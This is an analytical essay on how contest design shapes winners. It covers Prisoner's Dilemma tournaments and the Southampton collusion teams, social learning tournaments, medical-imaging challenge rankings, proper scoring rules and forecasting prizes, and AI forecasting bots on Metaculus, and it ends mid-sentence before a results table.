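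Axelrod argued that the second tournament began at a higher level of sophistication, which made its results "much more valuable as a guide to effective choice". There is a good case for this, because a strategy that succeeds against people who have studied it has passed a harder test than one that wins by surprise. Everyone knew which program had won the first tournament, and it was simple enough to describe in a sentence, yet it won again. Some programs, such as Tester, took advantage of the leniency that Axelrod's report had recommended.

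But the second victory is not independent confirmation of the first. If another program had won the first round, entrants would have read different advice and submitted different programs, and Tit for Tat might have met fewer partners suited to it. The second victory is good evidence that Tit for Tat is hard to exploit even when opponents expect it, but weak evidence about how well it would do among programs whose authors had never heard of it.

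Entrants who can see a winner tend to imitate it, and not only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (2018) describes contests in which entrants could see one another's scores and copy one another's work. Most of them copied the leading entry, and the solutions became increasingly alike. Axelrod's entrants had only a report and had to write their own programs, so the winner probably influenced them less. Still, an organiser who wants a second, independent sample of strategies should collect it before publishing an analysis of the first.

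### A world built for the contest

Axelrod's tournaments inspired one on when an individual should copy others instead of learning by trial and error. The organisers offered a €10,000 first prize and received 104 strategies (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010, *Why Copy Others?*). No standard game existed for this question, so they invented a simulated world, and its rules could easily have determined the answer.

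The world had 100 possible behaviours, each with a payoff that occasionally changed. Individuals began life knowing none of them. In each round, an individual made one of three moves:

- Innovate, which taught it a new behaviour at random, with an accurate payoff.
- Observe, which taught it a behaviour that someone else was performing, with possible errors.
- Exploit, which meant performing a behaviour it knew and collecting the payoff.

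Individuals with higher average payoffs had more offspring, who normally inherited their parent's strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of a simulation. The ten best strategies from a round of pairwise contests then competed all at once under a range of conditions.

The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information. Neither the organisers nor their expert committee had expected copying to do so well, particularly since players gave up no more by innovating than by observing. In more than half of all Observe moves in the first stage, the copier learned nothing new.

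Rendell and colleagues then varied their own assumptions:

| Change to the simulated world | Result |
|---|---|
| More frequent or larger copying errors | Almost no change in the ranking |
| More stable payoffs, or more individuals observed at once | The top two sometimes swapped places |
| discountmachine rewritten to learn only by innovating | It came last |
| Copying errors no longer introduced new behaviours | The top two kept their places |
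| Copiers no longer benefited from others' choice of what to perform | Copying did poorly |

The last test shows that copying won because individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who copied them got a behaviour that someone had already selected. The assumption that others display their best behaviour is plausible for an animal looking for food, but less so for a firm that keeps its best methods secret. Rendell and colleagues, unlike Axelrod, tested which of their rules the conclusion depended on, so readers can judge where it applies. They also acknowledge some limits that they did not test, such as individuals being unable to recognise or communicate with one another.

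The measure of success also affected who won. Rendell and colleagues scored strategies by their share of the population, which is sensible for studying how strategies spread through evolution. But when they filled a population with copies of a single finalist, the strategies that had ranked highest in the tournament tended to produce the lowest average payoffs, because they had relied on other strategies' discoveries. An organiser who wanted strategies that make a whole group better off would have favoured the lower-ranked finalists.

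The organisers later held a second tournament with new rules, described in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024). It drew 51 entries by its February 2012 deadline. In separate versions of the world, individuals could improve behaviours they already knew, choose whom to copy, or move between populations. Failed copying now taught the copier nothing, so errors could not introduce new behaviours. As before, strategies that did more of their learning by copying tended to score higher, and the same two people, Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap, won. Miu's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Human Culture* (2017), reports that the order of the top ten hardly changed when the organisers varied the rate of change, the copying failures and two other settings.

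The second social learning tournament is a better replication than Axelrod's second tournament, because the organisers changed the rules substantially. But they kept the assumption that mattered most, that observers see only what others choose to perform. The results of the first social learning tournament had also been public since 2010, so entrants could learn from them that copying worked well.

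### When a measurement picks the winner

The organisers' choices can matter just as much in medical-imaging contests, where entrants don't play against each other. Most of these contests ask for software that outlines something in a scan, such as an organ or a tumour, and the organisers compare its outline with an expert's. In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) surveyed 150 contests and recalculated the rankings for 56 outlining tasks from 2015.

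One popular measure, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest gap between the two outlines. A variant ignores the worst 5% of the gaps. Suppose one program stays within 2 mm of the expert's outline almost everywhere but adds a stray speck 40 mm away, while another is 5 mm off all the way round. The second program wins on the original measure, by 5 mm to 40 mm, but loses on the variant, by 5 mm to 2 mm. In one of the real tasks, switching to the variant moved the program ranked last of ten to first.

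Organisers must also combine the results from many scans. Here are two invented programs, scored by how much their outlines overlap with the expert's (1 is perfect):

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Program B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

B wins on the mean, but A wins on the median, and also when we rank the programs on each scan and average the ranks. In some of the real tasks, a change of this kind altered almost every team's rank. Maier-Hein and colleagues found that ranking teams by their mean score gave the most stable winners. Stability is useful, but it doesn't make a measure the right one. For example, a hospital that cannot tolerate a terrible outline on one scan in three should prefer B, even if another rule gives steadier rankings.

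The choice of expert also changed the ranking, in 15% of comparisons between experts using overlap and 62% using the Hausdorff variant. When Maier-Hein and colleagues resampled the test scans at random, allowing repeats, the original winner stayed reliably in first place in only 21% of tasks on overlap and 9% on the variant. Some organisers left missing results out of the average, which gave entrants a way to cheat. Under that rule, a quarter of the 419 losing programs could have come first by not submitting their worst outlines.

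Maier-Hein and colleagues listed 53 details that describe a contest's design and recommended that organisers publish them all beforehand. MICCAI, the conference that hosts many of these contests, used a shorter version of the list for its 2018 proposals. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provided free software that helps organisers show how uncertain a ranking is. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2024) repeats the warning that organisers who ignore instability may pick a winner by chance.

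Publishing the design early stops organisers from choosing a measure after they see whom it favours, but it does not ensure that the measure is suitable. In the 2018 survey, organisers gave a reason for their measures in only 23% of tasks.

### Purposes and accidents

Every organiser has to prefer some results to others, and some of these preferences define the contest's purpose. Axelrod's decision to count points instead of wins is one of these, because the tournament was about doing well in a situation where both players can gain. Someone who would rather count wins wants a different contest. The mix of kingmakers, however, was accidental, and as far as Axelrod's reports show, so were the exact payoffs and the use of one stage instead of two. None of these follows from the goal of playing the Prisoner's Dilemma well, and at least two of them could change who came first.

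A scoring choice that serves the purpose of one contest may be arbitrary in another. Ignoring the least accurate 5% of a tumour outline makes sense if doctors only need the tumour's approximate size, but not if they will aim radiation at everything inside the line. To check a choice, an organiser can try to justify it before any entries arrive, using only what the ranking is meant to show. If the choice can be justified, it belongs in the rules, where entrants can aim for it. Otherwise, the organiser can recalculate the ranking with the plausible alternatives, and should hesitate to name a single winner if first place changes.

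## What happens when entrants work as a secret team?

Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in 2004 and 2005 to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. They kept his payoffs and round-robin format, but added events with noise and let researchers enter more than one program. Several entrants realised that a group of programs could help one of its members win.

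A team from the University of Southampton had the most success with secret teamwork. In *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain how their programs worked. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich, rivals from Graz, describe their own team and give many of the results.

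| Event | Programs | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, standard | 223 | Southampton |
| 2004, noisy | 223 | Southampton |
| 2005, standard | 192 | Slany and Kienreich |
| 2005, noisy | 165 | Southampton |
| 2005, one program per entrant | 50 | APavlov, by Jia-Wei Li |

In 2004 there was no limit on entries, and Southampton submitted four teams of 28 programs. These 112 programs made up just over half the field. (Grossman's 2004 news report, *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, put Southampton's total at 60.) Southampton's programs took the top three places in the standard event. The best one scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the best program submitted by anyone else. Rogers and colleagues, who write mainly about the noisy event, give a margin of 13%.

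The organisers limited each institution to 20 programs for 2005. Southampton won the noisy event again, averaging 433.8 points a match, 5% more than the runner-up, the leader of another team.

### Feeding the leader

Each Southampton team had one leader, and the other programs were its helpers. The programs could not communicate outside the game, so they identified themselves through their moves. Every match began with a fixed sequence of cooperation and defection, one for leaders and another for helpers, which each program played whatever its partner did. It then compared the partner's opening moves with the two sequences:

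- A helper that recognised its leader cooperated for the rest of the match, while the leader defected.
- Two helpers cooperated with each other.
- A helper that did not recognise its partner defected for the rest of the match.
- A leader that did not recognise its partner cooperated twice and then played Tit for Tat.

The table shows what this is worth over 200 moves, leaving out the opening sequence. The last column assumes that each player's move flips 10% of the time, as in the 2005 event.

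| Player | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, defecting against a helper | 1,000 | 882 |
| Helper, cooperating with its leader | 0 | 82 |
| Either of two players who always cooperate | 600 | 578 |
| Rival in mutual defection with a helper | 200 | 258 |

Without noise, each helper can therefore put its leader about 800 points ahead of a rival. The opening sequence reduces the gain slightly. If it takes seven moves, the leader can earn 5 points on each of the remaining 193, or 965 in all.

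The leader did not need to play especially well against entrants outside its team. Southampton's 2005 leader played Tit for Tat against them, and the organisers' own copy of Tit for Tat, which had no helpers, finished 33rd in the same event with 388.2 points a match.

### Recognition through noise

A short opening sequence is risky because a stranger may play it by chance, but a long one takes up moves that the leader could use to score. In simulations without noise, Rogers and colleagues found that the best length was about seven moves, whatever the size of the team or the field.

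Noise adds another problem, because a single flipped move can stop two teammates from recognising each other. With 10% noise, the chance that both teammates play their sequences of *L* moves without an error is 0.9^(2*L*), which is only 23% at seven moves. Shorter sequences raise that chance but make it harder to tell strangers from teammates. There are 2^*L* possible sequences and a team uses two of them, so the average chance of telling a stranger from a teammate is 1 − 2/2^*L*. The best length in the noisy simulations was three moves. At that length, both teammates play their sequences without an error 53% of the time, but team members mistake a stranger for a teammate a quarter of the time.

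Rogers and colleagues used an error-correcting code, as engineers do when they face the same problem sending data over an unreliable line. The sender turns a short message into a longer sequence of moves, chosen so that any two valid sequences differ in many places. If a few moves flip, the result is still closer to the intended sequence than to any other valid one.

| Opening sequence | Tells a stranger from a teammate | Teammates recognise each other |
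|---|---|---|
| 3 moves, no correction | 75% | 53% |
| 7 moves, no correction | 98% | 23% |
| 7 moves, corrects one error | 88% | 72% |
| 15 moves, corrects three errors | 94% | 89% |

Southampton used the seven-move code in 2004 and the fifteen-move code in 2005. The 2005 results suggest that the code made a large difference. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, counted how often each leader defected while its helper cooperated. Southampton's leader did so on 64% of moves, the leader from Li's team on 47%, and Slany and Kienreich's on 10%. The full counts imply that the three leaders earned roughly 750, 610 and 270 points per match with their helpers. Slany and Kienreich's leader therefore got little more from its helpers than an unrelated program would have. The pair had not designed their programs for noise, and they won the event without it.

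### Hitmen, clones and a false name

Slany had already entered a team of this kind in a 1988 competition. In 2004 and 2005, Slany and Kienreich called their leader the Godfather and its helpers Hitmen. On the first move, the Godfather cooperated and the Hitman defected. The Godfather's next two moves encoded when the next check would come, between 8 and 26 moves later. These repeated checks made it hard for an outsider to pass as the Godfather for long.

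They also submitted an "Emperor" with 11,110 clones, but the organisers admitted only one of the clones. To estimate how another 100 clones would have changed the 2004 standard event, these entrants added 1,000 points to each of their own leaders' scores and 200 to everyone else's. By that estimate, their best leader would have beaten Southampton's by 43%.

To show that an entrant could hide a team, they sent in two more cooperating programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, Constantin Ionescu. They put deliberate mistakes in the email to make it convincing, and the organisers apparently never noticed. One of these programs came fifth in the 2005 standard event.

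### Was it a fair win?

Southampton's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), openly called the method collusion and quoted the team's leader, Nick Jennings, as saying that it "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". Kendall told Grossman that nothing in the rules forbade the method. Slany and Kienreich add that the call for entries expressly allowed cooperating strategies.

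Others thought the result had little to do with Tit for Tat. Agoraphilia's *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) disputed that anyone had dethroned it. A reader in the online discussion *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (kliuless, 2004) doubted that the method was in the spirit of a game in which every player is supposed to want to win. Kendall conceded that multiple entries made it hard to tell whether the method would beat Tit for Tat under the original rules.

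Rogers and colleagues compare their method to kin selection, the biological theory that animals make sacrifices for relatives because relatives share their genes. The comparison is reasonable, and their work on recognition shows how cooperation can survive noise. But Axelrod had asked how a self-interested player should treat strangers. Southampton played Tit for Tat against strangers, and that strategy needed 19 helpers to get from 33rd place to first. The win was legitimate under the rules, but the tournament no longer tested what most people thought it did.

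### The cost to everyone else

Three teams of 20 took part in the 2005 noisy event, making up 60 of the 165 programs. Au and Nau compared how the other 105 programs played among themselves with how the whole field played:

| | 105 independent programs | All 165 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 31% of moves | 13% |
| One cooperates, one defects | 38% | 32% |
| Both defect | 31% | 55% |

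Based on these percentages, the average score falls by about a fifth, from about 438 points a match to about 348. The teams helped their leaders win by lowering the field's average score. A contest that ranks entrants only by their own scores can therefore reward cooperation within a group even when that cooperation leaves everyone else worse off.

Secret teams can also change the ranking of programs outside the team. In the 2004 standard event, the best outsider was the organisers' Grim, which cooperates until its partner defects once and then always defects. It finished seven points ahead of OmegaTitForTat, Slany and Kienreich's solo entry, which plays like Tit for Tat but tries to escape from alternating defection. Trying to restore cooperation is useless against a helper that will never stop defecting, so a field full of helpers favoured Grim. However, Grim also played 0.92% more games,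 which is enough by itself to explain such a small lead. Nobody can rerun the event to settle the matter, because Harper and colleagues list its source code as unavailable.

### Limiting entries and checking identities

The simplest remedy is to accept one program per entrant, as the organisers did in a separate event in 2005. A higher limit may not stop secret teams. In Grossman's report on the 2004 event, the Southampton team said it had entered far too many programs and would have won with around 20, and it did win with 20 the following year.

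Au (2006), in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, recalculated the 2005 noisy results with fewer helpers. DBSz, the best independent program, moved into first place when Au removed nine or more of each team's 19 helpers. Removing one more helper from every team raised DBSz's average by 3.9 points and the Southampton leader's by only 0.33. Au wrote DBSz and so had an interest in the result, but the closely related DBS also succeeded in the noisy 272-strategy tournament, which suggests that DBSz's strength was genuine. Au had also entered the full 20 programs. They cooperated with outsiders too, and most rivals' scores fell when Au removed 18 of these programs.

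Limits on entries work only if organisers know who the entrants are. In the *Fifth KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2005), entrants to the stricter division had to reveal their real identities and could not share the code that chose their moves. Rules like these would have excluded Constantin Ionescu, but not a group of real people who each wrote their own program and agreed on an opening sequence. Slany, who taught 750 students a year, pointed out that all of them could in theory have entered.

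Organisers could instead look for suspicious play, but programs can appear to collude when they aren't colluding. Slany and Kienreich's program, OmegaTitForTat, finished a close second to APavlov in the single-entry event. They noticed that two very low-scoring programs had kept cooperating while APavlov defected, but then found that the same two had done this with OmegaTitForTat, which had no helpers. Both leading programs had probably triggered the behaviour by accident while trying to restore cooperation.

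Slany and Kienreich also proved that no general procedure can always decide from two programs' code whether they collude. The proof relies on programs that may run forever, so the result is less of an obstacle in a contest, where every match ends and the organisers can read all the moves. But they cannot tell from the moves whether the programs' authors had an agreement.

### Changing the scoring or the format

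Another option is to score each team by its members' average, which removes the reward for having helpers give up points to raise a leader's score. In the 2005 noisy event, Southampton's team averaged 379.9 points and Li's team 351.7, both well below DBSz's 408.0.

But a team without a leader can still gain by cooperating internally and defecting against everyone else. Suppose *m* of *n* programs do this, while the others all cooperate with one another. Ignoring noise and the opening moves, the average scores per move are proportional to:

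- Team member: 3*m* + 1(*n* − *m*)
- Outsider: 3(*n* − *m*) + 1*m*

Without noise, a team comes out ahead only if it makes up more than half the field, as Slany and Kienreich show. Noise lowers that threshold by making it harder for outsiders to cooperate. In Rogers and colleagues' noisy simulations, a team of three among 18 other programs averaged 2.306 points a move, just above the best outsider's 2.298. Ranking the team by its members' average score would therefore not have stopped it from winning, and organisers can do this only if they know which programs belong together.

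Other researchers proposed repeated rounds, so that helpers who sacrificed themselves would drop out and leave their leader without support. This worked moderately well without noise. Rogers and colleagues tested three such formats with 10% noise and counted how often a member of their team won:

| Format | Team of 3 | Team of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single round-robin | 86% | 96% |
| Ecological: high scorers gain copies in the next round | 77% | 94% |
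| Remove the program with the lowest total so far | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the lowest scorer in the latest round | 49% | 55% |

Eliminating the program with the lowest total made the problem worse. The helpers lost points to their leader but recovered them by cooperating reliably with one another. Weaker outsiders therefore dropped out first, and the team became a larger share of the field. Rogers and colleagues attribute the lower figures in the last row to luck, since one bad round could eliminate any program.

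Their simulated field was fairly easy to exploit because it included programs that always cooperated or moved at random. The real field in 2005 was harder to exploit, but Southampton's helpers still averaged about 377 points, compared with roughly 348 for the whole field, so they would probably have survived the early rounds there too. The later paper *Collective Strategies With a Master-Slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial-Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that letting programs play only their neighbours on a grid may not help either.

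Kendall later took a different approach with Li and Hingston, two of the 2005 entrants. In *Engineering design of strategies for winning iterated prisoner's dilemma competitions*, they evaluate strategies against many fields of opponents drawn at random from a larger set, so a leader would often have to play without most of its helpers. Organisers can also use ratings that don't change when copies of an entry are added, but these may not protect against helpers that aren't copies.

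### Recognition without a conspiracy

Slany and Kienreich predicted that programs produced by evolutionary algorithms would eventually cooperate in groups without anyone planning it. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, found that evolved strategies did learn to recognise copies of themselves. Agents that train together in a cooperation contest might do the same, and no rule about honest entry would prevent it. An organiser could detect any resulting harm by comparing what each entrant's partners earn when the entrant is present and when it is absent.

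## Do forecasting tournaments find lasting skill, and do their prizes reward honest forecasts?

Southampton's helpers could raise their leader's score because points in the Prisoner's Dilemma depend on what the partner does. Forecasters can't affect one another's scores this way, because predicting who will become President of Russia doesn't change the result. A forecasting tournament is therefore a cleaner test of whether the top scorers are skilled and of how a prize affects the entries.

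### Why honesty gives the best expected Brier score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The Brier score, where lower is better, will be (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other part, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when the report matches the belief and positive otherwise. So reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

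The Brier score must square the error to reward honest forecasts. For a forecaster who believes an event is 60% likely, the table compares expected scores under the Brier score and under a rule that uses the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

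Under the plain distance, this forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and they can rank forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, for which one forecaster reports 90% and another 51%. The 51% forecast has the better expected Brier score, but the 90% forecast does better under the spherical score, which is also proper. An organiser's choice among proper rules can therefore affect the ranking.

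### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, was the most successful of the five university teams in IARPA's tournament. It recruited thousands of volunteers and submitted their combined probabilities. It also ran experiments on the volunteers, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

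In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, and to work either alone or in teams that shared information and debated their reasons. Some volunteers learned about probability, for example to start from how often similar events had happened before. This training took less than an hour and improved scores by roughly 10%. Teamwork also improved accuracy. Because the assignment was random, differences in talent are unlikely to explain these results.

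After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. Accuracy improved again, and the project produced the tournament's best forecasts in each of the first two years.

A high forecasting score usually reflects both skill and luck. Luck does not carry over to the next year's questions, so a group picked for its high scores will normally do less well the second time. This drop is called regression to the mean, and its size shows how much of the first result was luck. The superforecasters would have fallen all the way back to the average in the second year if their first scores had been pure luck, and would have kept their whole lead if those scores had been pure skill.

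*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that the superforecasters kept their high accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) puts the correlation between a forecaster's results in one year and the next at about 0.65, and reports that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% the following year.

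These two figures are less consistent than they seem. If scores follow a bell curve, people in the top 2% average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, we would expect them to average about 1.6 above it the next year. That is still better than roughly 94% of forecasters, but only about 27% of the group would remain in the top 2%.

The elite teams probably account for much of the difference. Superforecasters spent their second year working with other excellent forecasters, and Mellers and colleagues list this "enriched" environment among the reasons for the superforecasters' success. Their second-year scores therefore reflect both lasting skill and the help of stronger teammates. The researchers could have separated the two by keeping a randomly chosen half of the top performers off the elite teams.

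Evidence that doesn't rely on the elite teams also points to real skill rather than luck. In another 2015 article, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. Individual differences in accuracy were surprisingly consistent over time. Forecasters who scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge did better, as did those who updated their forecasts often.

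### Did the same methods keep winning?

The M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, compare methods instead of people. Entrants receive the past values of many series, such as monthly sales or yearly population, and forecast their next values.

| Competition | Number of series | What did best |
|---|---|---|
| M1, 1982 | 1,001 | Simple methods did about as well as complex ones |
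| M3, 2000 | 3,003 | Theta, a simple statistical method |
| M4, 2018 | 100,000 | A hybrid of a classical formula and a neural network |
| M5, 2020 | 42,840 | Averages of machine-learned decision trees |

No single method remained the best. Theta had become one of the organisers' benchmarks by M4, and more than a dozen entries beat it. The organisers reported that none of M4's six pure machine-learning entries beat a simple average of three classical methods. Two years later, machine learning dominated M5. The methods had improved, but the data had changed too. M4's series came from many unrelated sources, while M5's were all sales figures from Walmart stores, so a program could learn from one product how another was likely to sell.

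Since the first competition, forecasts that combine several methods have tended to beat the methods they combine. Theta itself averages a forecast of the long-run trend with one that exaggerates recent movements. M4's runner-up was a weighted average of nine standard methods, and M5's winner averaged several models. The M-competitions have therefore been better at identifying a good principle than a lasting champion. Similarly, in the reruns of Axelrod's tournaments, programs that cooperated with strong partners kept doing well even when a different program took first place.

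### Why the best forecaster may not win

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2021), the probabilist David Aldous uses simulations to show that the winner of a large tournament may be unlikely to be among the most accurate entrants, even with a good scoring rule. This can happen although the more accurate of any two entrants will probably score better.

Suppose, for example, that 100 events each have exactly a 50% chance of happening. One perfect forecaster says 50% every time, scoring 0.25 on each question and 25 in total. Fifty rivals each say 40% or 60% at random, so they are always wrong by ten percentage points. A rival scores 0.16 on a question when the error points toward the actual outcome and 0.36 when it points away, for an expected total of 26.

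Each of the fifty rivals has only about a 14% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, but at least one of them will do so more than 99.9% of the time. The winner is therefore almost always someone whose mistakes happened to improve their score. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the perfect forecaster would come first about 96% of the time.

Adding entrants makes the winner's identity less informative about skill unless the organisers also add questions. Looking at a group instead of one person also helps. The Good Judgment Project's top 2% included many people, so a few lucky ones had little effect on the group's average.

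### What a prize for first place does

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty if forecasters want the best expected score. Many care more about their rank, because prizes, job offers and titles go to those at the top. Witkowski and colleagues note that even the Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% a title and free travel to a conference.

Suppose ten entrants all believe that an event is 60% likely, and the best Brier score wins. If all ten report 60%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them reports 100% instead, that entrant's expected score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, but they win outright whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time.

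The others now have a reason to change their forecasts. If the nine honest entrants do nothing, they share the remaining 40%, or about 4.4% each. One of them could take the whole 40% by reporting 59%, which is slightly closer than 60% if the event doesn't happen. Someone allowed two entries could report 100% in one and 0% in the other, and be certain to win if everyone else stayed honest.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled this problem in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, using two forecasters who predict a single event. Each wants a good score but also gets a bonus for beating the other. As Witkowski and colleagues summarise the result, forecasters who care about rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

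Forecasters can also stand out without exaggerating, by moving slightly away from their honest estimates. In another of Witkowski and colleagues' examples, three people must guess a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all of them give the honest estimate of 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one answers slightly less than 0.5 while the other two stay at 0.5, that person wins almost half the time.

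Entrants do use such tactics. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's annual contest to predict the results of the US college basketball tournament in 2017. Landgraf told Kaggle afterwards that the winning entry came from two models, one of the games and one of what the other competitors would submit. Landgraf then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This was sensible and within the rules, but Kaggle did not receive Landgraf's most accurate forecasts, and the tactic took effort that could have gone into predicting basketball.

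The harm from strategic forecasts depends on whether organisers want an accurate combined forecast or want to know which entrant is best. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) shows that, under some assumptions, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Honest forecasts tend to rely too heavily on information that everybody shares, and exaggeration partly corrects for this. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts outperform simple averaging and can take advantage of honest reports. Even if strategic forecasts improve the average, organisers who want to identify the best entrant still have a ranking that rewards gambling.

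### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks a single winner without using chance cannot make honesty strictly the best policy. Entrants can choose from infinitely many reports but there are only finitely many possible winners, so an entrant can sometimes misreport slightly without changing who wins.

Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of winning. They call it ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. For a single event with *n* entrants, an entrant's chance of winning is:

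1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*R* − average *R* of the other entrants)

Here *R* is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score, where higher is better. Every entrant starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with their score relative to the others' scores. The chances always add up to 1. Entrants cannot influence each other's scores, so they can raise their expected chance of winning only by raising their own expected *R*, and honest reporting does that.

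In the example with ten entrants, an honest report has an expected *R* of 0.76 and a report of 100% has 0.60. Under ELF, reporting 100% therefore lowers an entrant's chance of winning from 10% to 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.76), or 8.4%. Under the ordinary rule, it raised the chance from 10% to 60%.

Under ELF, however, the best forecaster rarely wins. The formula never gives anyone a chance above 2/*n*, which is 20% with ten entrants and 2% with a hundred. With several questions, ELF averages each entrant's chances across them, so adding questions doesn't raise this limit. The most accurate entrant is still more likely to win than anybody else, but often only slightly. For two entrants and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no method that rewards honest forecasts and satisfies some mild conditions can do better.

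They also propose I-ELF, a version for many questions that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to the entrant who wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%, provided the events are independent. To keep entrants honest, I-ELF also requires them to believe that learning about one event would tell them nothing about another. Questions about the same election in neighbouring states would break both conditions.

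"Approaches" can mean very slowly. Suppose the best of ten entrants has an expected Brier score of 0.15 and the other nine have 0.20, which is a large gap. By our calculation, the best entrant's chances of winning are roughly these:

| Questions | ELF | I-ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.5% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10.5% | 60% |
| 40,000 | 10.5% | 96% |

If everyone reported honestly, adding up Brier scores would usually find the best entrant within a few hundred questions. No forecasting tournament asks 40,000 questions, so organisers who use these lotteries encourage honest forecasts but choose their winner almost at random, which most would find hard to accept. They could publish a ranking based on ordinary scores and use the lottery only to award the money, though some entrants would still gamble with their forecasts for the prestige of ranking first.

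*WOMAC* (2025) proposes a method without a lottery. It compares each entrant's forecasts with the best combination of the other entrants' forecasts instead of with the outcomes, which involve a lot of luck. This could reduce the problem that Aldous describes, but its effect on honesty is harder to analyse.

Another solution is to pay every forecaster according to their own score. Honesty then maximises expected pay, and the organisers don't have to pick a winner. Witkowski and colleagues explain that this is rare outside laboratories because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is easier to administer. Netflix's $1 million prize for better film recommendations would probably have drawn far less publicity if it had been split into thousands of small payments.

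### AI entrants

Most of the recent evidence about AI forecasters comes from the forecasting website Metaculus. Its main public contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to people and machines. NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025) reports that an AI system built by the British company Mantic came eighth in a 60-question contest in 2025. In the spring 2026 Cup, humans took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that an AI won for the first time in September 2026.

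Aldous's argument applies to these results. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) stresses the role of luck in a contest with about fifty questions a season. Finishing first among hundreds of entrants on so few questions is weak evidence that a system is the best. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August. This is stronger evidence of skill, because luck can easily put one entrant at the top but is much less likely to put five of the same kind there. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, still considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

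Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison in a series called FutureEval. It sets ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, against a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus explains its spring 2026 method in detail, and three of its choices address problems described above.

Metaculus asked the bots 297 questions that it could later score, on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to the price of petrol. The Pros answered 99 of these, mostly chosen at random from each week's batch. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half.

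Metaculus chose the bot team using only questions that the Pros did not answer. If it had picked the ten bots with the best scores on the shared questions, some would have made the team through luck on those questions, and that luck would have inflated the team's score against the Pros. The Pros had also earned their places through their past records.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. If the bots gave an event a 60% probability, the Pros gave it 50%, and it happens, the bots gain about 18 points. This logarithmic rule is proper, but its penalty grows without bound as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Witkowski and colleagues show that this makes the rule unsuitable for their lotteries.

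Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score in six seasons:

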